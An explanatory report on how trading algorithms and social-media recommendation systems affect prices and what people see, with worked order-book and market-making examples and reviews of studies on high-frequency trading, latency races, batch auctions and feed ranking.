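# How far trading algorithms and recommendation systems shape markets and public opinion, and how autonomous they are

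## What the systems are and what it means to shape an outcome

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. A recommendation system is a program that selects and ranks items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user of a website or app. Trading programs send a large part of the orders on major exchanges, and recommendation systems choose most of what people see on social media. How much either kind of program changes prices or opinions is largely a separate question from how much control people keep over it.

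### How an exchange matches orders

Most large exchanges run an order book, the list of buy and sell offers waiting at each price. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use one. The paper gives the example of an invented asset that trades in lots, a lot being the smallest quantity the exchange allows. The highest price a waiting buyer offers, the bid, is $1.50. The lowest price a waiting seller will take, the ask, is $1.53. The three-cent gap is the spread. Buyers are waiting for two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and several more at $1.48.

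Traders call an order that joins the list and waits a limit order, and an order that trades at once a market order. Here is what four different orders would do to this book, each arriving when it stands as just described:

| Arriving order | New bid | New ask | New spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 3 lots, paying at most $1.48 | $1.50 | $1.53 | $0.03 |
| Buy 3 lots, paying at most $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.53 | $0.02 |
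| Sell 4 lots, accepting at least $1.50 | $1.49 | $1.50 | $0.01 |
| Sell 4 lots, accepting at least $1.47 | $1.48 | $1.53 | $0.05 |

In the last row, the exchange's matching program sells two of the four lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48, for an average of $1.4925. No lot sells at $1.47, because a trade happens at the price of the order that was already waiting. This single order used up the higher offers to buy, so the best remaining offer, the bid, fell two cents to $1.48. In the row above, the seller sets a higher minimum price, so two lots sell at $1.50 and the other two stay in the book as the new ask.

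When several orders wait at the same price, the exchange needs a rule for which trades first. *MIT201*, the London Stock Exchange's guide to its trading system, ranks displayed orders ahead of hidden ones and, broadly, earlier orders ahead of later ones. A trader who reaches a price even a fraction of a second before others therefore has an advantage.

Liquidity means how easily traders can buy or sell large amounts of an asset without moving its price. Gould and colleagues follow earlier work in dividing it into tightness (how little it costs to buy and soon sell again), depth (how large an order it takes to move the price by a given amount) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a random shock). The order book in the example is shallow. If buyers had been bidding for forty lots at $1.50, the same sale would not have moved the bid.

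Much of the waiting supply comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. The gap has to cover the risk of getting stuck with an asset that loses value and the risk of trading with somebody who knows more than they do, but it can be tiny. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives a sample order book for Microsoft shares with a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069. A market maker who bought and then sold a thousand shares at those prices would earn seven dollars.

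Margins like that favour firms that trade very often and can withdraw an outdated offer before anyone accepts it. High-frequency trading (HFT) is algorithmic trading that relies on very fast reactions, many orders and short holding periods. Many market makers work this way. Plenty of algorithmic trading is slower. For example, a program may spread a pension fund's sale over a whole day.

### What a recommendation system does

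The European Union's Digital Services Act, whose text Prighter's *General Provisions* reproduces, defines a recommender system as a "fully or partially automated system" that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information. The definition includes search results and any other system that determines the "relative order or prominence of information displayed". Read literally, it may even cover a list sorted by date. People ordinarily use the term more narrowly, for a program that picks items for a particular user, usually based on records of what that user and others have done.

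On social media, the result is an algorithmic feed, a stream of posts that a recommendation system has selected and ordered. It is usually compared with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The two differ in content as well as order. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter in early 2023, notes that the engagement-based feed also included accounts that users did not follow. The chronological feed showed about 4,800 such accounts, compared with 7,400 followed accounts, because a retweet by a followed account shows the original author's post.

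Amplification is the extra exposure an algorithm gives an item compared with a stated baseline. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) measures it on X, formerly Twitter, by comparing how often a type of content appears in the "For You" feed and in the chronological "Following" feed. The paper notes that the two feeds draw on different pools of posts and rank them differently, so the figure combines both effects. The baseline is not neutral either, because a chronological feed favors accounts that post more often.

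### Activity, effect and autonomy

Public discussion of trading algorithms and recommendation systems tends to conflate three claims: that the algorithms carry out much of the activity, that the outcome would have been different without them, and that they decide for themselves.

Suppose a fund manager decides to sell four lots at once into the example book, at any price down to $1.47. A count of trading activity will record an algorithmic trade if a program sends the order and a human trade if a clerk types it. Either way, the fund gets the same prices and the bid falls to $1.48, so using the program makes no difference to the price. Now suppose the program splits the sale into four parts and waits for new buyers between them. The bid may never fall to $1.48, so here the program does change the outcome. The share of volume traded by programs would be the same whether the program split the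 sale or sent it all at once.

On Amazon, a count of clicks on recommendations clearly overstated how many visits the recommender caused, and probably by a lot. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) studied the browsing logs of 2.1 million people who visited the site between September 2013 and May 2014. Roughly 30% of visits to product pages came through a click on a recommendation. But someone looking at winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat may have wanted a hat anyway, and would have searched for one. Allowing for this, they estimated that at least 75% of the clicks they examined would probably have happened without the recommendations. The two percentages can't be multiplied to get a figure for the whole site, because the 30% counts every kind of recommendation, while the 75% covers only the "Customers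 who bought this also bought" list on some 4,000 products that had a sudden surge of visitors.

A program can have a real effect without deciding for itself. An investor can leave a stop order with an exchange, an instruction to sell once the price has fallen to a chosen level. Under the London rules, the order stays outside the book until the latest automated trade is at or below the stop price, and then enters as a market order. In the example, the fund's sale would trigger a stop order left at $1.48. If that order is larger than the remaining demand at $1.48, the bid falls again. Without the stop order, the bid would have stayed at $1.48, so the order has shaped the price. The exchange's computer only compared the latest trade price with a level the investor had chosen, perhaps days before.

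The same holds for feeds. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan and Saha, 2025), 585 people saw an imitation of Reddit's page of popular posts, with identical posts in different orders. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement (recorded actions such as likes, replies and shares), though participants rarely gave rank as a reason for their choices. Because the researchers set the order, the difference came from position on the page, and it would occur whoever or whatever chose the top post. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or good people judged the posts to be, which is a reason not to treat a shift in attention as a shift in opinion.

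Surprising results are poor evidence of autonomy. Facebook changed its ranking in 2016 to favour personal posts. According to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), political content then rose, both in volume and as a share of posts. The estimate relies on a statistical forecast of what feeds would have contained without the change, and the precision of such a forecast is hard to trust in a presidential election year. Even if the estimate is right, people at the company chose the new rule and misjudged its effect, and their mistake is not evidence that the ranking program had aims of its own.

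An automated system carries out a task without a person performing each step. An autonomous system can choose how to act, over some range of situations, without human direction or approval. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and researchers have developed formal scales for it. The British legal test for algorithmic trading concerns automation. Under the rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, a system has "no or limited human intervention" if it makes decisions about orders "according to pre-determined parameters", all of which people may have set in advance.

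The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) makes a similar distinction. It described algorithmic trading as rules-based and judged that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread production. In the Bank's survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some autonomous decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. These figures rely on the firms' own descriptions and cover uses from fraud detection to customer service, so they are weak evidence about trading in particular.

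### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe what would have happened without an algorithm. Researchers have to approximate it, and each way of doing so leaves something out.

Figures such as the percentage of orders that programs send, or of page views that start from a recommendation, show how heavily people use a system, but they cannot show what would have happened without it.

A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. It can reveal cause and effect under real conditions, but only if the rest really did stay the same. The Amazon study worked this way. Sharma and colleagues looked for products whose visitor numbers suddenly jumped while direct visits to a product recommended beside them stayed flat. The flat line suggests that interest in the recommended product had not changed, so they could put any extra clicks on it down to the recommendation:

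*clicks caused per visit = extra clicks on the recommendation ÷ extra visits to the first product*

In a hypothetical case, a television appearance brings a book 1,000 extra visitors, and clicks through to a recommended second book rise by 30, a rate of 3%. The weakness of this measure is that it can include visitors who came for the first book, also wanted the second, and would have searched for it without the link.

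In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets the algorithm, so the groups are alike on average and any later difference between them must come from the algorithm or from luck, which statistics can bound. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment on a Latin American shopping site in which 600,000 users either received recommendations or did not for a month. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. Such an experiment cannot show what would happen if a whole society got the algorithm, or if it stayed in place for years.

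Audits send test accounts into a system and record what it serves to accounts that behave in a given way. They cannot by themselves show what the system does to real people. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that even if recommendations lead a test account to slanted videos, a person who ignored the recommendations might have watched something more slanted. So they ran bots in groups of four. All four watched the same 60 videos from a real user's history. One then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three followed a fixed rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar. On average, the rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos, and the difference was largest where the real user had watched the most far-right material. Because the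 real users had recommendations on their screens when they made their choices, the study does not show what people would watch on a YouTube without a recommender.

Researchers can simulate a world without the algorithm as often as they like, but the results hold only as far as the model resembles the real system. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) allows a direct comparison with a field experiment it describes, which randomly assigned active users of X to a curated or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The paper's own simulation of a chronological feed instead assumes that users see only the prominent accounts they retweeted in the previous month. In the simulation, engagement drops on average and spreads more evenly over the accounts people already follow. That may be true of X as well, but the model rules out discovering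 a new account through a friend's retweet, as Twitter users evidently did in 2023.

Market simulations have the same difficulty. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) describes a program that matches artificial orders by price and then by time, much as a real exchange does. Exchanges publish their matching rules, so these are easy to reproduce, but how traders react to one another is much harder to model. Gould and colleagues concluded that many order book models resembled real order books poorly and had yet to reproduce several well-established facts about ordinary trading.

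## How trading algorithms work and how much trading they do

Trading algorithms differ mainly in the job a firm gives them. An execution algorithm carries out a large order somebody has already decided on. A market-making algorithm keeps offers to buy and sell in the order book. A latency arbitrage algorithm looks for offers whose prices are out of date, often by a millisecond or less.

### Splitting a large order

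Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares without pushing the price down, and its trader picks an algorithm that sells at 10% of market volume. The trader enters the stock, the quantity and the 10% rate, and usually a minimum price and a finishing time. The algorithm also needs a live feed of the market's trades.

The rule is to keep the program's sales at 10% of everything traded since it started. Its own sales count towards that total, so when other people trade 45,000 shares it sells 5,000, not 4,500:

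*shares to sell = other traders' volume × 0.10 ÷ 0.90*

The first fifteen minutes might go like this:

| Five-minute period | Others trade | Program sells | Left to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Second | 18,000 | 2,000 | 93,000 |
| Third | 90,000 | 10,000 | 83,000 |

The order is complete once others have traded 900,000 shares. That might take a morning, but on a quiet day it might take so long that the order misses the fund's deadline.

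The program still has to turn each 5,000 shares into orders. It may offer a few hundred at a time at the ask and wait for buyers. If it falls behind the 10% target, it can sell at the bid instead to catch up, which gives up the spread. The fund's trader does not choose the timing or price of these small orders.

A common alternative aims to match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all the day's trades with larger trades counting for more. The program follows a forecast of how trading volume will be spread over the day. If 12% of the volume usually comes in the first half hour, it sells 12,000 shares of a 100,000-share order then, whether or not the market is busy that morning. It will finish on time, but its share of the volume will vary if the forecast is wrong. Cocksedge (2026), in *Beyond the Data*, reports a trade magazine's 2025 survey of hedge funds in which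 74% of respondents used VWAP algorithms, 67% used percentage-of-volume ones, and 68% used algorithms that search for orders hidden from public view (respondents could evidently name several).

### Quoting both sides

When more people sell to a market maker than buy from it, it builds up an inventory of shares that may lose value. In *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008) worked out how a market maker should adjust its quotes as this happens. *Performative Market Making* (2025) still uses their model as its baseline.

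The inputs are the mid-price *s* (halfway between the best bid and the best ask), the number of shares held *q*, the volatility of the price *σ*, the time left in the trading session *T − t*, and a number *γ* for how much the market maker dislikes risk. From these the program calculates a reservation price, which is what a share is worth to this particular market maker given what it already holds:

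*r = s − q × γ × σ² × (T − t)*

The formula comes from putting a price on risk. In the model, holding *q* shares until the end of the session carries a cost of ½γσ²(T − t)q². The paper's simulations use a mid-price of $100, a volatility *σ* of 2, a *γ* of 0.1 and a session length *T* of 1. Halfway through such a session, the cost is 10 cents times the square of the inventory, or 10 cents for one share, 40 for two and 90 for three.

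A market maker holding two shares would therefore reduce its risk by 30 cents by selling one, so it should accept any price above $99.70. Buying a third would add 50 cents of risk, so it should pay at most $99.50. The reservation price is the average of the two, $99.60, which matches the formula's result of 100 − 2 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5. Avellaneda and Stoikov first derive the formula for a trader who just holds the shares, then show that it is approximately correct for one who keeps quoting.

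Next, the program sets the gap between its bid and its ask:

*spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) × ln(1 + γ/k)*

Here *k* describes how quickly the chance of a trade falls as a quote moves away from the mid-price. With the paper's value of 1.5, the spread is $0.20 + $1.29 = $1.49, half on each side of the reservation price. To the nearest cent, the quotes are:

| Shares held | Reservation price | Bid | Ask |
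|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $99.25 | $100.75 |
| 2 | $99.60 | $98.85 | $100.35 |
| −2 (sold but not yet bought back) | $100.40 | $99.65 | $101.15 |

The market maker lowers both its asking price and its bid when it holds two shares. Under the model's assumptions, its next trade is about 3.3 times as likely to be a sale as a purchase, so its inventory tends to move back towards zero.

Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulations comparing their safer strategy with a simpler one that kept the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price. The simpler strategy earned more on average, but its results varied more.

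*Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) points out that the model also leaves out an exchange's minimum price step, the queue of orders at the same price, order sizes and fees. The model assumes that the market maker can update its quotes continuously and at no cost. On a real exchange, a new quote takes time to arrive, and other firms make money from the delay.

### Picking off stale quotes

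Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, with a bid of $10.00 and an ask of $10.01 on both. A large buyer then pushes the bid and ask on the first exchange up to $10.03 and $10.04. For a moment, a market maker's offer to sell at $10.01 is still available on the second exchange.

A latency arbitrage program compares price feeds from two exchanges. Its rule can be very simple. If the bid on one exchange is higher than the ask on the other by more than the cost of trading, the program buys at the lower price and sells at the higher. For example, if the ask is $10.01 on one exchange and the bid is $10.03 on the other, it sends orders to buy 500 shares at $10.01 and sell 500 at $10.03, for a gain of $10 before fees. The trade carries some risk because the $10.03 bid may be gone by the time the sell order arrives.

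Meanwhile, the market maker's program has detected the same price change and sent a message cancelling the old offer. The exchange acts on whichever message reaches it first, so firms pay for co-location, which means keeping their own computers in the exchange's data centre. Market makers can recover their losses by quoting wider spreads, and economists have tried to measure how much this costs other investors.

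### What people choose and where machine learning comes in

In each of these cases, people pick the strategy and set most of the numbers that govern it. The fund's trader chose to sell and set the 10% rate. An arbitrage firm decides which exchanges to compare and how large a price gap to act on. According to Hummingbot's *Guide to the Avellaneda Stoikov Strategy*, users of the trading program can set *γ* by hand or let the software calculate it, and can choose the length of the session. They can't choose the volatility, which depends on the market.

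Some desks also automate part of the choice of algorithm with "algo wheels", software that allocates orders among brokers' algorithms under rules the desk has set. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), a research firm that interviews investors' trading desks, found that about 47% of British desks and 40% of continental European desks use them.

In trading algorithms, machine learning mostly supplies estimates. A VWAP algorithm needs a forecast of the day's volume. Any execution algorithm needs to estimate whether a sell order waiting at the ask will be filled before the price moves away, and a model trained on past orders can calculate the odds. The rule that uses an estimate can stay the same when machine learning supplies it.

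Market makers can also use forecasts. Avellaneda and Stoikov assumed that the market maker has no view on where the price is heading. Later models drop that assumption, and *Dealing with the Inventory Risk. A solution to the market making problem* (2011) mentions one that allows for predictable price movements. A machine-learning model could supply the predictions. In more ambitious research, such as *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a program learns how to quote by trial and reward.

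Outsiders can't easily tell how far firms have gone in practice, because firms have little reason to publish a forecasting method that works. In 2025 the Bank of England described algorithmic trading as rules-based, which suggests that learned components mostly operate within fixed rules. Some trading desks also have too little data to learn much from. Cocksedge reports that Eric Brown, a currency trader at the fund manager T. Rowe Price, told a conference in February 2026 that his firm might send a handful of trades a week through algorithms. Brown thought that sample was too small to draw significant conclusions from.

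### How much of the trading is high-frequency

The best-documented estimate for Europe comes from *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. It covered every order message and trade in 100 shares from nine countries on twelve trading venues in May 2013. High-frequency trading (HFT) made up 24% or 43% of the value traded, depending on the method used to measure it.

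The first method classifies trading by the type of firm doing it. The researchers used company websites, press articles and industry events to identify firms whose main business was HFT, and found 20 among 394 groups. They then counted all trading by those 20 as HFT and excluded everyone else's.

The second goes by speed. If the fastest 10% of a firm's changes and cancellations in a given share came within 100 milliseconds of the original order, all of that firm's trading in that share counted as HFT. Breaking the total down by type of firm shows where the extra 19 percentage points come from:

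| Type of firm | Share of all value traded | Part that counts as HFT by speed |
|---|---|---|
| HFT firms | 24% | 19% |
| Investment banks | 61% | 22% |
| Others | 15% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | 43% |

Investment banks account for most of the gap between the two estimates. The first method excludes their fast trading desks. The second includes those desks but can also count slower orders that the same bank handles for clients in the same share. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treat 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound.

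Neither bound is firm. The speed method gives 37% with a cut-off of 50 milliseconds instead of 100, and 60% with a cut-off of 500. On the Milan exchange, the speed method gives a lower figure (20%) than classifying by type of firm (25%). In Madrid, classifying by type of firm gives 0% because no HFT firm was a direct member of the exchange, while the speed method gives 32%.

HFT's share of "activity" also depends on whether one counts the value traded or the orders sent. The same 20 groups that accounted for 24% of the value traded sent 58% of the orders, because HFT firms make smaller trades and cancel more of their orders.

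ESMA's later *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) gives a higher official figure. It used data from 52 venues in 24 countries and put HFT at around 60% of the volume traded in shares in 2018 and 2019. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 24% and 43%, because it covers a different set of venues and uses the legal definition of HFT that the EU had by then. That definition requires fast infrastructure, no human intervention in individual orders, and an average of at least two messages a second in one financial instrument or four across all of them. HFT may well have grown, but these figures don't show by how much.

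The figures for London are older. WatersTechnology's *Predatory Algorithms On the Prowl* reports that the London Stock Exchange linked 32% of the value traded in its order book to high-frequency trading in early 2010. Bouveret and colleagues found a share of between 21% and 32% there three years later.

American estimates tend to be higher and vaguer. The *Equity Market Structure Literature Review* (2014), by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cites an earlier SEC document that put typical estimates of high-frequency trading at half of US share volume or more. MMI, an association of firms that use automated trading, told the SEC that its members accounted for about 20% of daily volume, a figure that leaves out all non-member firms.

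### All algorithmic trading, and the "60–75%" figure

ESMA attributed 60% of trading in European shares to HFT alone, so algorithmic trading of every kind must have made up more than that. In derivatives, by contrast, about 70% of trading was still non-algorithmic at the end of 2019. Bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until the middle of that year, but within a quarter or two algorithms other than HFT accounted for around 80% of bond trading. The way venues classified or reported their trades may partly explain such a sudden change.

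In India, algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of the value of cash share trades by the end of February 2025, according to National Stock Exchange data cited in *Trading with machine* (2025), a Business Standard editorial. People traded most of the value in that market until 2023–24, while algorithms had dominated derivatives for most of the preceding decade, which is the reverse of the European pattern.

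The often-repeated claim that algorithms account for 60–75% of share trading in the United States has no clear origin. WatersTechnology published an early version, apparently around 2010, stating that between 60 and 75 percent of the New York Stock Exchange's daily volume "is estimated to be automated". It covers only that exchange and does not say who made the estimate.

According to doc.surf's *High frequency trading*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, HFT firms alone accounted for a similar share, 73% of all US "equity order volume" in 2009. If that means orders sent, their share of actual trades could be far smaller, as it was in the European sample.

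Cocksedge attributes 60–73% of trading in American shares to algorithms of all kinds, citing a 2022 survey by the Bank for International Settlements and estimates from JP Morgan and Bloomberg. That survey covers currencies and derivatives traded off exchanges, so it is an unlikely source for a figure about American shares. The range may be roughly right, but it is unverified, because none of the three versions comes with a data set or method that a reader could check.

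Any figure for the share of trading done by programs is also ambiguous, because every trade has two sides. Suppose programs place half of the buy orders and half of the sell orders that trade, and the orders match at random. Programs then do 50% of the buying and selling, but 75% of trades have a program on at least one side.

### How much institutional investors hand to algorithms

Pension funds, fund managers and hedge funds mostly use algorithms through the execution programs their brokers offer. Surveys of these investors give lower figures for algorithmic trading than surveys of whole markets, but the two are not directly comparable because the investor surveys measure how investors choose to carry out their own orders.

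In Europe, investors' trading desks reported sending about 35% of their volume through algorithms in 2025, according to Crisil Coalition Greenwich. The firm saw signs that this share had leveled off, at least temporarily, because many desks will still pay a human broker to find a buyer for a difficult order. The 35% probably understates how much trading algorithms do, since a broker who takes an order by telephone may use an algorithm to fill it.

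Hedge funds report heavier use. In the survey that Cocksedge describes, about 63% of respondents used algorithms for more than half of their trading by value in 2025, up from 59% a year earlier, and almost a third used them for more than 80%. These are percentages of respondents, so they do not measure algorithms' share of the market, or even of hedge funds' own trading.

The available American figure is narrower still, because it covers only program trades, which are orders for a whole basket of shares at once. Despite the name, a human broker can handle them. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. Equity Program Trading Market Trends* found that US managers executed 46% of their program trades electronically in 2024. Program trades make up about 13% of the value these managers trade, so the electronic ones account for only around 6% of the total.

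## What algorithms do to prices in ordinary trading

The best evidence on how algorithms affect prices comes from studies of single exchanges. Most of the effects they find in ordinary trading are small, changing the spread by fractions of a cent or the timing of a price change by seconds or less.

### The switch to automated quotes in New York

Spreads on the New York Stock Exchange narrowed between 2001 and 2005 while algorithmic trading grew. Either trend could have caused the other, or something else could have caused both. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, a 2008 working paper that became a journal article in 2011, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found that a stock's spreads tended to be narrower in months with more algorithmic trading. But the relationship reversed once they removed market-wide changes. To identify the cause, they needed an event that increased algorithmic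 trading in some stocks before others.

Until 2003, clerks at the exchange typed in each stock's best bid and ask by hand and could barely keep up. That year, the exchange introduced software called autoquote, which published an updated quote whenever the order book changed and so gave algorithms much fresher prices to act on. The exchange switched it on for six heavily traded stocks on 29 January, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for all the rest on 27 May.

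Because stocks switched to autoquote on different days, its effect can be separated from that of the rising market that spring. On a given day in March, some stocks had autoquote and others did not, but all of them faced the same market. If, for example, spreads narrowed by 3% in the first group and 2% in the second, market-wide causes would account for the 2% and autoquote for the remaining 1%. This reasoning would fail if the exchange had picked stocks whose spreads were about to narrow anyway. That seems unlikely, because the exchange set the order in late 2002, mainly favouring large, active stocks and market makers who were open to new technology.

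The comparison covered 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. Among the largest fifth of companies, autoquote cut the quoted half-spread (the distance from the mid-price to the bid or ask) by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), roughly a tenth of its 2001–2005 average. The half-spread that investors actually paid fell by only 0.17 basis points, or 17 cents on a $10,000 trade. Fewer shares were available at the best price, so large orders benefited slightly less than small ones. Autoquote had no reliable effect for the smallest two-fifths of companies, possibly because most of them switched to it on the last date, leaving little to compare.

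Hendershott and colleagues also asked who benefited, by splitting what an investor pays into two parts:

*half-spread paid = market maker's revenue + price impact*

Say the mid-price is $10.00 and an investor buys at $10.02. Five minutes later the mid-price is $10.015. The investor paid a half-spread of 2 cents, but the market maker has sold something now worth 1.5 cents more, so its revenue is only half a cent. Market makers lose the other 1.5 cents to buyers who know more or react sooner.

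After autoquote, price impact fell by more than the half-spread did for shares in large and medium-sized companies, so market makers earned more per trade even though investors paid less. The researchers had expected competition to reduce market makers' revenue. They attribute the increase to algorithms withdrawing outdated quotes before anyone could take advantage of them, and to the first firms with good algorithms having few rivals.

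The evidence is weakest in attributing autoquote's effect to algorithms, because the software also gave human traders fresher prices, and they may have caused some of the narrowing in spreads. Hendershott and colleagues reply that electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active stocks, which is hard to attribute to people typing faster. Algorithms were therefore probably the main cause, though human traders may also have contributed.

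### Lasting and temporary price changes

Price discovery is the process by which trading brings new information into a price. A fast trader can help this process by buying as soon as good news arrives, or harm it by pushing the price further than the news justifies. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) uses Nasdaq data to examine whether high-frequency trading (HFT) firms mostly help or harm it.

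They treated every price as the sum of two parts that nobody can observe directly:

*price = lasting value + temporary error*

The lasting value moves when new information arrives and stays at its new level, while the error fades. If a share jumps from $20.00 to $20.05 and soon settles at $20.03, three cents of the jump were lasting and two were temporary.

The statistical model estimates how quickly errors usually fade and how large they tend to be, then uses this to split each price movement into a change in lasting value and a temporary error, without waiting for the price to settle. CFA Institute's *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2015), a digest of the study, explains that the model works in one-second steps, 23,400 per trading day. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a hidden quantity from noisy readings. The researchers could then check whether HFT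 firms were buying when the lasting value rose or when the error did.

Overall, high-frequency trading (HFT) firms traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, including on the most volatile days. They did this with orders that trade immediately, which made up 25% to 42% of trading volume, depending on the size of the company whose shares were traded. Their waiting orders did worse because other traders tended to accept them just before the price moved against the HFT firm.

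This is weaker evidence of causation than the New York comparison. HFT firms may be trading on public news, in which case slower traders would have moved the price a little later. Their trades predicted price changes only seconds ahead, so prices may be more accurate for only seconds. That matters to anyone trading in those seconds, but probably not to a company that uses its share price to decide whether to build a factory.

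### Counting the races

Ordinary market data omit most of the race to trade on an outdated quote, because they record the completed trade but not the failed attempts.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), a working paper published as an article in 2022, uses messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including notices that a trader's order arrived too late to trade or that a market maker's cancellation arrived too late. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain the messages. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

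The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent messages to act on the same offer at nearly the same time, at least one of them was trying to trade, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. They treated two messages as nearly simultaneous if the second arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 microseconds to respond. Two messages less than about 180 microseconds apart were therefore usually reactions to something else, such as a price change on another exchange.

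The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four a day. Across all the shares, the first successful message beat the first failure by 79 microseconds on average, and most commonly by 5 to 10 microseconds. These margins are so thin that small random delays inside the exchange's computers let the later message win in about 4% of races. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average FTSE 100 share's day but accounted for about 22% of the index's trading volume.

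The average FTSE 100 race was worth only about £2, or half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). Some winners lost money because the price did not move as they expected. Six firms won 82% of the races. In races, they did about 80% of the trading against waiting orders but supplied only 42% of those orders, so much of their profit came from slower traders who had placed the others.

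To work out what this costs other investors, Aquilina and colleagues assumed that market makers recover their race losses by quoting wider spreads to everybody. Race profits came to 0.53 basis points of the trading done outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. The average spread, on the study's measure, was a little over 3 basis points. Removing the races would therefore lower the cost of trading by about a sixth:

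*0.53 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 17%*

That percentage depends heavily on what counts as a race. It drops to 7% if the messages must arrive within 50 microseconds of each other. It rises to 42% with a three-millisecond window, which includes firms with slower equipment but may also include some traders who were responding to later news.

The study's best-known figure, about $5 billion a year in race profits worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion), is much rougher. It comes from applying the London rate to 2018 trading volume on the world's stock exchanges. Other countries' markets work differently, and American trading is spread over many more exchanges, which creates more chances for prices to differ between them. The estimate also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies.

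### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges' rules cause the speed races. When an exchange processes orders one at a time, one trader's order has to come first even if everyone learns the news at the same moment, and that trader can take all the profit. Firms therefore still gain from being slightly faster than their rivals, however fast the industry gets.

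Their alternative is the frequent batch auction. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together. All trades would happen at a single price, where the amount people want to buy matches the amount they want to sell.

In the earlier example of latency arbitrage, the fastest firm gained $10 by buying 500 shares at a market maker's outdated price of $10.01 and selling them at $10.03. In an auction, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer before the interval ended. If it failed to, several firms would have to outbid each other for the shares, which would push the price close to $10.03 and give most of the $10 to the market maker.

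Speed would still help when news arrived at the end of an interval. A firm that reacts 100 microseconds faster than the market maker could use that advantage only in the last 100 microseconds of each tenth of a second, or 0.1% of the time.

The London data strongly suggest that latency arbitrage is widespread, though some in the industry deny that there is much of a problem. Bill Harts, then head of the trading firms' lobby group MMI, said in 2016 that widespread latency arbitrage was a myth. Aquilina and colleagues think the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about but matters to large investors, who trade enough for half a basis point to add up.

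Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*. In their model, batch auctions are better for investors if the only risk to market makers is a race to trade on public news. Once some investors have private information, the auctions may not be better, because they let market makers charge a markup and earn a profit. The markup could cancel some or all of what investors gain from ending the races.

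The strength of this objection depends on how much private information there is in real markets. In the London data, races produced about 31% of all price impact, and other trading produced more than two-thirds. Some of that must come from investors who knew something the market maker did not, so the objection applies to a large part of the market. The 17% saving doesn't refute the objection, because it is calculated from the same theory as the proposal, and Budish is an author of both papers. The calculation also assumes that all of the market makers' savings would reach investors, which Eibelshäuser and Smetak dispute.

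### Comparing the gains with the costs

Algorithms narrowed spreads in New York, but races between algorithms seem to have widened them in London. These findings are compatible because the two studies compare algorithmic trading with different alternatives. The New York study compares it with a clerk at a keyboard in 2003, while the London study compares the 2015 market with a hypothetical one that is equally automated but doesn't reward being first. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move to electronic trading made trading cheaper overall, mostly before the mid-2000s, so investors can be much better off than in the 1990s and still pay more than necessary.

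*Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality (2021)* found that the benefit extends beyond New York. Across 42 markets over eleven years, algorithmic trading generally improved liquidity and made large investors' orders cheaper to carry out, with stronger benefits in large stocks than in small ones. But it also increased short-term volatility. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013), by contrast, found that more very fast trading on Nasdaq was associated with lower short-term volatility and more shares on offer in the order book. The results may conflict because Nasdaq differs from the average of the 42 markets, or because the Nasdaq study looked only at the fastest trading. The effect on spreads is better established than the effect on volatility.

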